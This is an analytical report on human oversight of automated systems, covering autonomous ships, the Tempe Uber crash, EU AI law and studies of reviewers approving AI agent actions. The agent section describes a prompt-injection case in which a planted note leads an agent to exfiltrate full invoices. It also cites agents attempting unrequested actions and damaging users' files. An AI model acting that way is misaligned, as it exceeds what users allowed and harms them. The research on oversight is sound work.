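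California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks, and the Teamsters union backed them. The 2023 bill would also have required a report on how the technology affected public safety and employment in trucking. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills, arguing that the state's existing regulators could handle safety. In the first veto message, he told the state's labour agency to work on reducing the effects on jobs. In Boston, city councillors proposed requiring a human operator in driverless taxis in 2025.

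The 2023 bill reasonably named both aims, so legislators could judge each on its merits. On safety, an operator in a driverless truck would find it as hard to stay attentive as did the driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. On jobs, the operator would keep a wage that the truck's owner wants to stop paying. A separate labour programme could meet the second aim without putting a bored person in the cab, provided the state carries it out.

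The shipping industry has so far discussed seafarers' jobs more than it has provided for them. In its objection to the draft MASS Code, the Cook Islands asked how IMO would ensure "a just and equitable transition" to other work for seafarers, particularly those from developing countries. It did not demand that every ship keep a fixed number of people aboard. Other delegations wanted the experience-building phase to consider how autonomous ships would affect seafarers and the states that supply them.

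A crew requirement would only partly address the Cook Islands' concern. It would keep some posts aboard for a time, but many of the new posts will be in shore centres. In the trials so far, these centres are in countries such as Norway, Japan and Belgium. A seafarer from a developing country may be qualified to monitor a ship remotely but have no right to work in the country where the centre is. Governments could use the experience-building phase to record how many posts are removed from each ship, how many are created ashore, and who gets them.

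## Who answers when something goes wrong

A master who takes a post in one of those shore centres becomes legally answerable for a ship, just as a master aboard is. People often defend crew rules by arguing that software can't lose a licence or go to prison, so someone who can should be in charge. Whether having such a person makes a ship safer depends on what they can do besides take the blame.

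### Four meanings of "responsible"

Asking who was responsible for an accident can mean asking who had the authority to decide, who could have changed the outcome, who has to pay, or who should be blamed and punished. If a man runs his own small boat aground, he is the answer to all four questions, but on a large ship each question may have a different answer.

The table shows one version of events at 02:40, in which the second officer sees the fishing boat but has to call the shore centre before overriding the navigation system.

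| Meaning | What it involves | Does the second officer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to decide | The right to choose what the ship does | No, the shore centre has to agree |
| Power to change the outcome | The information, time and means to make a difference | Very little, because the call uses up the time |
| Liability to pay | The duty to compensate people for damage | Usually not, because the owner pays |
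| Exposure to blame or punishment | The risk of prosecution, a lost licence or public anger | Yes, as the officer on watch |

The officer could be prosecuted even though they had almost no chance to save the fishing boat. A rule requiring a crew can easily lead to this, because being named in the log is enough to expose someone to blame but gives them no power over the outcome.

### The master's right to refuse

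A ship's master has unusually strong legal authority for an employee. SOLAS forbids anyone, including the owner, the charterer and the company operating the ship, to prevent the master from taking a decision that he or she judges necessary for safety or the environment. Under the International Safety Management Code, the company must also confirm in writing that the master has "overriding authority" in these matters. If the owner wants the cargo in Rotterdam by Friday and the master thinks the weather is too dangerous, the master can wait.

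Being at sea strengthens this authority in practice, because the crew takes orders from the master and the company can't easily send a replacement before the next port. If the master works ashore, a manager who dislikes a decision can easily give the ship to someone else. SOLAS would still forbid this if the aim was to get round the decision, but the manager can always give another reason for changing the rota.

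If the master works for a separate remote-operations company, the owner is the employer's customer. The owner can apply pressure without giving an improper order, because it can take its next contract to a centre whose masters cause fewer delays. Many owners already hire outside companies to manage their ships and crews, so this pressure is not entirely new. But under those arrangements the master is aboard and at least sees the weather that the owner wants to ignore.

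A change of master during the voyage also makes it harder to assign responsibility. Suppose one master refuses at 16:00 to take a ship through a strait in fog, and at 18:00 the next one agrees. The fog may have thinned, or the company may have waited for someone more compliant. If the ship then runs aground, the second master will have been in command, perhaps without knowing why the first refused. The MASS Code's rule of one master at a time ensures that someone is always identifiable as in command, but that person may not have made the decision that mattered. A company could reduce this problem by logging each refusal with its reasons, showing the log to the next master, and barring managers from changing the rota during a dispute.

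A master's location also affects who can prosecute. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, after a collision on the high seas only the flag state and the accused person's own country may bring charges. If a Filipino master in a Norwegian centre commands a Panamanian ship, Norway cannot prosecute him, although he and much of the evidence are there. A coastal state can prosecute over a collision in its own waters, but it may have to extradite the master first. After the Solong's collision, its master came ashore in Britain, where police could arrest him. A master in a distant shore centre could be harder to hold to account than one aboard.

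### Who pays for the damage

The person on watch rarely pays for an accident, even when a court blames them for it. Centre for Maritime Law's *Unity Ship Group SA v Euroins Insurance JSC (The Happy Aras)* (2026) analyses a January 2026 ruling about a small bulk carrier that ran onto the Turkish coast in March 2023. The master, who was on watch, had sent the lookout below to make tea, missed a turn and kept no proper lookout. He later made false entries in the logs.

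The shipowner wanted the cargo's insurer to contribute to the rescue costs of about $3.14 million under general average, an old rule by which ship and cargo owners share the expense of saving a voyage. The court held that the master was incompetent, which made the ship unseaworthy, and that the owner had not shown reasonable care in appointing him. The insurer therefore did not have to contribute.

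The Happy Aras was a conventional ship, but the same reasoning could apply to an autonomous one. Courts accept that a master can be incompetent because they don't know the ship's systems, so an owner who puts someone without proper training in charge of navigation software could lose in the same way. That risk gives owners a financial reason to train masters, even if no one is punished.

Another part of cargo law could have a worse effect. The Hague Rules, which governed the cargo on the Happy Aras, generally excuse an owner for damage that the master or crew cause through negligent navigation, provided the owner took proper care to make the ship seaworthy. It is unclear whether a software error would count, because the rule refers to the master, mariners, pilot and servants of the carrier. If it doesn't, an owner might save money by keeping a person nominally in charge, because a court could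 excuse that person's mistake but not the same mistake by software.

When two ships collide, each owner generally pays in proportion to its ship's fault. With an autonomous ship, the fault may lie in the software, the sensors, the maintenance or the remote watch, and the victim has to prove it from records that other people hold. According to IMO, one state at the session that adopted the MASS Code wanted the Code's preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for ships with more autonomy. Strict liability means that the owner pays for the harm whether or not anyone was negligent. The committee did not endorse the state's view.

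Strict liability already applies in shipping to the owners of tankers that spill oil. Extending it could encourage owners to pay for better oversight. As an invented example, suppose a $5 million collision happens once in 10,000 voyages, an average cost of $500 a voyage, and a second remote operator would halve the risk for $200 a voyage. An owner who always has to pay for collisions would save $250 a voyage in damages, more than the operator costs. If victims can prove fault only half the time, the owner would save just $125 and have no financial reason to hire the operator. The incentive would be weaker for the largest accidents, because shipowners can usually cap what they pay.

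Strict liability would also let victims be compensated without having to find a negligent individual. It would not settle whom to prosecute, or how to divide the cost when two autonomous ships collide. The IMO's Legal Committee, which deals with liability, has agreed on a revised road map for its work on autonomous ships. Until governments agree on new rules, courts will mostly have to apply rules written for ships with crews.

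Friedman points to a possible gap in the Law of the Sea Convention, which defines pollution as something that people introduce into the sea. If software causes a spill without human intervention, she argues, the spill might not count as pollution, and keeping a human role in the MASS Code could help close the gap. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because people still own the ship and decide to send it to sea. Linking the company legally to a spill would be a poor main reason to put someone on watch.

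### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that an operator can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the technology. Her argument has five steps:

1. The people who design, manage, regulate and operate an automated system all have some control over it.
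2. The operator often has little control when the system fails, because automation has weakened their awareness and skills and then leaves them an emergency at the last minute.
3. Law and custom still treat the operator as being in charge. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles.
4. After a widely publicised accident, journalists and officials concentrate on what the operator did wrong.
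5. The operator therefore gets more of the blame than their share of control justifies, while people with as much control or more get less.

Elish's main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, but the control room had given them misleading information about the cooling water. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. A pilot then raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. Airbus had already begun replacing this type of sensor because of icing, but the news report Elish quotes mentions this only in its second half.

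She also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. Newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer.

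The argument is plausible, but a few well-known accidents can't show how often operators take too much blame. Elish also writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. The operators at Three Mile Island and on the Air France flight made serious mistakes, so they deserved some criticism. Showing that they were blamed too much requires comparing the blame with what each person could have changed. Investigators of a later accident involving a self-driving test car collected much of the evidence needed for this comparison.

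### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to monitor it and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds.

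| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculated that a collision was imminent, but held back the brakes for a second without an alert | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently | Was looking at the road |
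| 0.02 | Disengaged when she took the wheel | Began to steer left |

Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The NTSB concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The software also could not work out that Herzberg was crossing, because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians trying to cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this.

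Uber's engineers limited the self-driving system's braking so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent stops, and relied on the driver to handle real emergencies. They also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off in self-driving mode, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that both systems could run together.

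About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The second person had recorded unusual events and could also notice a hazard or remind the driver to watch the road. A camera filmed each driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.

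Arizona had even treated the driver's presence as a reason to require less of Uber. An order of 1 March 2018 required a company testing a car with nobody inside to declare in writing that the car could reach a reasonably safe state if its system failed, but exempted companies that kept a person in the car. The state had no process for checking the declarations, so one from Uber might have changed nothing. But the state assumed that a person in the seat could make up for a safety feature the car might lack, and the driver on this trip did not make up for it.

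The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

Only the driver faced criminal charges. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the county attorney Sheila Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day (2019), a law firm, noted that she gave no further explanation. Her office had taken the case because the local prosecutor had previously worked with Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

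Vasquez's lawyers argued that she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging app and that the company should share the blame, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*. The NTSB's evidence about the phone counts against the claim about the app but supports the claim that Uber should share the blame. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, questions whether anyone could reasonably respond instantly in such a case. Two to four seconds is very little time to react after 19 passive minutes, but Vasquez was not watching, so her reaction time was not the main problem.

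Tempe therefore supports Elish's argument only in part. Vasquez could have prevented the death, and she chose to stream a show when her job was to watch the road. She deserved some of the blame. But people at Uber had more control over the risk, and none of them faced charges. They decided how the software would brake, whether it would warn her, how many people would be in the car and whether anyone would check on them.

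This may have been legally justified, because careless management is not always a crime. Uber still settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019), and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state.

### How the Solong's master differs

The Solong's master was also probably not keeping a lookout, and he received a prison sentence. But his case fits the moral crumple zone poorly, because he had the means to prevent the collision. His ship's systems had shown the tanker for more than half an hour, and he had left the watch alarm off himself. He could have called a lookout to the bridge at any time, whereas Vasquez could not bring back the colleague Uber had removed.

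Vasquez also had more reason to rely on automation than the Solong's master did. She was supervising a car that was designed to avoid other road users and had already taken her round the same route 73 times. The master had no reason to think an ordinary autopilot would avoid a tanker.

Both cases involve inattention, but the Solong's master largely controlled the conditions that made it so dangerous, while Uber controlled most of them in Tempe. If British investigators find that the Solong's owner knew its masters sailed with the alarm off and did nothing to stop it, the owner would deserve blame too, though that would not excuse the master.

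Masters of autonomous ships will often be closer to Vasquez's position. The navigation system will normally avoid traffic, and the company will choose its alerts and decide how many ships each person watches. If a master misses a fishing boat under these conditions, a prosecutor should ask what the master could have changed with the time, information and authority available, and who had set those limits. Depending on the answers, the same lapse could justify a prison sentence or a change to the alert software.

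### What the threat of punishment can achieve

The best argument for a named, punishable person is that this person has a reason to refuse unsafe orders. A company may treat a fine as a business cost, but a master can't pass on a prison sentence. An owner who knows this may not give the order. Elish herself accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way.

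Holding the master liable improves safety only if the master can refuse unsafe orders and is protected for refusing. Suppose obeying an unsafe order carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of prison, while refusing it carries a 1 in 10 chance of dismissal. Prison would have to seem 100 times as bad as dismissal for the threat alone to make the master refuse. Many masters would refuse anyway, out of conscience or fear for their own lives, but a master ashore is not in danger. Protecting people who refuse may therefore improve safety more than longer sentences would. SOLAS protects the master's decision, but a company can still decline to renew the contract of a master who has made too many decisions it disliked.

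Punishing people because of their rank can even discourage them from speaking up. Marine Link's *Solong Captain's Sentencing Highlights Rights Denied to Other Seafarers* (2026) describes the Phoenician M, a coal ship on which Colombian police found cocaine in October 2023. The captain reported this to the owner before leaving port. Turkish police later found more in a cargo hold, and a court sentenced the captain and the chief mate to 30 years under "command responsibility". This account relies heavily on campaigners and the mate's wife, and it does not include the court's full reasoning. If it is accurate, reporting the first discovery did not protect the captain. In 2025 IMO's Legal Committee adopted guidelines on the fair treatment of seafarers detained over alleged crimes, including on due process and wages. These would help after an arrest, but not when an employer punishes a refusal.

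Defenders of answerability also argue that investigators need someone to question, but the evidence for this is mixed. Vasquez told NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed otherwise. The judge did not believe the Solong master's account, and the master of the Happy Aras had falsified his logs. People who fear punishment have a reason to mislead investigators, and in all three cases electronic records were more reliable. But interviews can reveal what people have learned on the job, as when Vasquez and other Uber drivers told NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. People may share such knowledge more readily if it won't be used against them.

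After the crash, Uber let any employee in its self-driving division report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop. A shipping company could give remote operators the same right and publish how often they use it and what happens next. Governments could also require the company to name the manager who decides how many operators are on duty and which alerts they receive. That manager would have much of the power that Vasquez lacked and could answer for how they used it without being aboard.

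## Human oversight in AI law and what studies of it found

Laws on artificial intelligence rarely specify where a person has to be. They require that someone can supervise a system or takes part in its decisions, so they come closer to demanding oversight than most crewing rules do. A ship's officer watches for hours for a rare hazard, while a caseworker or software user typically accepts or rejects one proposed decision at a time. Researchers can count how often these reviewers are right, so there is much more experimental evidence about reviewing AI than about taking over a ship.

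### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has one of the most detailed mandates for human oversight. This mandate applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

The first requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under the third, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both.

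The fourth paragraph lists what the people assigned to oversight must be enabled to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
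- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

These are abilities, as in the MASS Code, so a provider can comply even if the overseer never uses them. The item on automation bias is unusual because it names a specific human weakness, but it only requires that people can stay aware of it, and a provider might argue that an on-screen warning is enough. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

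The fifth paragraph adds a check for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a false match can do the most harm when the police act on it.

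The high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. For systems embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation. There is therefore no record of how companies comply with Article 14 or how regulators enforce it.

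### Rules on solely automated decisions

European data-protection law has required human involvement for longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but that person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

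The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Britain's data-protection regulator anticipated this in guidance quoted in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021). It asked for reviewers who take an active part and have the authority and competence to go against the system. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later took a similar approach, treating a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Washington State's law on government facial recognition requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal effects, by trained people who have the authority to change the decision.

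| Rule | What it demands | Person, capability or result? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone takes part in the decision | Person |
| UK Act of 2025 | Someone takes part meaningfully | Person, with some capability implied |
| Washington State | A trained reviewer can change the decision | Person and capability |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system | Capability |
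| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a match | Persons, capability and a specific act |
| AI Act, Article 14(2) | Oversight aims to reduce risks | Result, but with no measure of it |

None of these rules specifies how many errors a reviewer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but only an experiment can show whether people press it when they should. Article 14 uses the word "effectively", which seems to call for at least some experiments. Companies will have a strong reason to prefer checklists, which are cheaper and easier to pass.

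### Nine roles for a person in the loop

A regulator has to know what a reviewer is for before testing whether the reviewer is effective. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles, which can overlap.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt a decision to the circumstances, or counter bias | A doctor who knows that the patient refuses blood transfusions |
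| Resilience | Act as a backstop when the system fails | A pilot who takes over from a faulty autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | An official who explains why a prisoner was refused parole |
| Dignitary | Ensure that a machine alone doesn't judge someone | A person who hears an appeal |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A doctor who makes the final decision after software advises |
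| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | An employee whose approval ticks a box |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader who has to approve each automated trade |
| Warm body | Keep a job | A driver kept in an automated truck |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A customer service agent who enters a caller's details |

A "warm body" role protects jobs, as some crew rules do. Crootof and colleagues point out that this puts the worker's interests ahead of those of the people the system affects. For example, protecting doctors' jobs could lead to more injured patients. The stand-in role is closest to nominal presence, although someone in it may also do useful work. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins.

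They advise lawmakers to state which role they want the human to play, since different roles need different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains decisions needs to know how the system reached them but needn't be able to change them. They also recommend regulating the whole system, because a rule aimed only at the human will often fail.

This advice also makes the evidence easier to interpret, because studies of accuracy are directly relevant to the corrective role but can't settle whether someone facing prison is entitled to have a person hear the case. That person must still listen, since an official who approves 200 recommendations in a morning gives the people affected neither accuracy nor much dignity.

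### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others ask for "meaningful" human input. His case against them has four steps:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
2. People can't do this reliably, because they accept wrong outputs, reject right ones and have trouble telling the two apart.
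3. The condition therefore leaves much of the risk in place, but makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can point to the person who was supposed to catch it, which makes that person a moral crumple zone.

If all four steps hold, a weak oversight rule can be worse than none. Researchers can test the second step, but the third also depends on what agencies would do without the rule, which is much harder to establish. The rule did harm if an agency would have rejected a flawed algorithm without a person to check it, but if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, even a mediocre reviewer may be an improvement.

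An agency can adopt a terrible system even without the reassurance of human oversight. Michigan's unemployment agency did so with MIDAS, which accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, and that 44 per cent were still wrong when a person had reviewed the case. The agency didn't assign cases to reviewers at random, so the difference may partly reflect which cases they saw.

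Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any planned human oversight would work. It could adopt the algorithm only if the public then reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process. Michigan would have had to test the accusations, and any reviewers, before sending the first letter.

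This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use the algorithm, but it could still fail in much the same way as the rules it replaces. An agency can write a justification that nobody outside has the time or expertise to challenge, then cite the public's approval when the system goes wrong. Requiring test results, rather than an argument that the system is appropriate, would make this harder.

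*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) replies to critics like Green that operators have sometimes caught automated systems' errors. The question, it says, is what makes oversight effective. It argues that an overseer has to meet four conditions, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists as causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For an officer on the bridge, the first three mean having the power to act, enough information and the discipline to pay attention. The fourth, wanting to do the job properly, is easier to forget. For example, a caseworker who has to write a page of explanation for every override has a reason to agree with the system.

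Green also wants evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, so the disagreement is only about whether people fail at oversight because of how they think or because of the job they are given. If the job is the cause, better conditions should improve the results, and some of the experiments below test this.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. People can act on a system's bad advice, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

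The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The finding about effort is useful because designers can change how much effort a correction takes. If accepting a suggestion takes one click but rejecting it means filling in a form, the interface makes people more likely to accept.

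*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. Switching to follow incorrect advice counted as automation bias, which occurred in 9.0 per cent of cases among the public and 3.9 per cent among the cadets. Training may explain the difference, but cadets also differ from the public in other ways, such as age and motivation. The experiment tested only whether people act on bad advice, not how often they miss something the AI fails to mention.

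Experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, often on tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three other studies found bias among experts on realistic tasks, but it was much weaker.

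This gives some support to the view that the job matters more than human nature. But the studies are few, and the experts in them knew researchers were watching. An official with a quota of cases may behave more like a crowd worker paid by the task than like a doctor in an experiment.

Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings about an algorithm's accuracy had only limited effects. Telling people about the problem is therefore probably not enough, and the part of Article 14 that relies on awareness may not work well.

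### When people have the final say

Reviewers can reject good advice as well as show automation bias, so researchers compare the accuracy of a person working with a system to the accuracy of each alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 such results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95 per cent of the arrangements, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, much as oversight laws envisage.

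Hedges' *g* measures the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. People and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 means the average combination scored at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores.

The average hides a large difference between cases. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, letting a person decide made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One experiment with the same design and interface shows both patterns:

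| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely spot a fake hotel review have little basis for deciding when the software is wrong. This is a serious problem for oversight laws, because as AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, as it did with the hotel reviews.

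Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By late October they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of the person and the AI (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only about 30 papers at each stage themselves, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong, but the pattern is strikingly similar to the earlier one despite the newer systems and different studies.

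Results were better in studies where the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. They were also better when the AI gave explanations, at least compared with people working alone, although explanations had made no significant difference in the earlier analysis. Both associations are exploratory and could reflect other differences between the studies.

Both analyses measure average performance, so they don't show that oversight is pointless. A government may accept a slightly worse average if reviewers prevent a few disasters. The baseline is also demanding, because an organisation doesn't always know beforehand whether its staff or its software will do better. But a government that justifies a reviewer on grounds of accuracy should at least find out whether the reviewer or the software is more accurate.

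### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents have given ordinary users a new kind of oversight role. An agent can read email, change files and spend money, and many agents ask the user for permission before they act, often dozens of times a day.

A single request may not contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose someone tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A malicious note in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file and ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

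In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how well people caught unsafe requests with four different approval screens. They divided 80 volunteers among the screens and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
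| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Better information clearly helped. With the last screen, people approved 37 fewer unsafe requests out of 120 than with the first, and blocked only seven more legitimate ones, so they weren't just refusing more of everything. The advantage of the last screen over the full log is less certain, because after adjustment the data were compatible with no difference. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

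*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) followed 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the request and allowed 94.1 per cent of those the task required.

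Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. One of the seven actions was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of 34 people in that group allowed it. Many travellers would welcome such a call, so it is a poor test of whether people were paying attention. Excluding the call, the group blocked about 68 per cent of the actions.

Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group did worse, blocking only about 40 per cent of the seven actions. People could have chosen "never" but picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable. Still, the results don't support the idea that people will be stricter if they write the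 rules themselves.

In real use, people see far more prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands. According to the developer site Hyrax, the testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent, while an automated classifier caught 89 per cent. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a decline that resembles the vigilance decrement.

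Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the agent and benefits when it runs longer without interruption. A full comparison would also need to include how many safe commands each side blocked, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large to be explained by a slightly cautious classifier.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. They may often dislike the approach rather than see a danger. But they evidently read the plans, so a company might get better oversight by asking users for a few important decisions than by asking about every command.

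Too many prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, where the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do. Because the study covered only reports of damage, it can't show how often automatic approval works out well.

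### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer who catches many errors can still make a system less accurate overall. Suppose a system gets 2 per cent of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of those errors but also overrides 3 per cent of the correct decisions. Out of 10,000 decisions, the system gets 200 wrong and the reviewer corrects 80, which leaves 120. The reviewer also overrides 294 of the 9,800 correct decisions, which brings the total to 414 errors and raises the error rate from 2 per cent to about 4.1 per cent.

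If a system's error rate is *e*, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and overrides a share *f* of its correct decisions, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. When the system is usually right, *f* matters far more than *c*, because the reviewer sees many more correct decisions than errors.

| Change to the example | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Error rate |
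|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 200 | 2.0% |
| The reviewer described above | 414 | 4.1% |
| The reviewer catches every error | 294 | 2.9% |
| The reviewer wrongly overrides 0.5% instead of 3% | 169 | 1.7% |
| The reviewer sees only 500 flagged cases, which contain 120 of the errors | 163 | 1.6% |
| A second person must agree to each override, and accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones | 195 | 1.9% |

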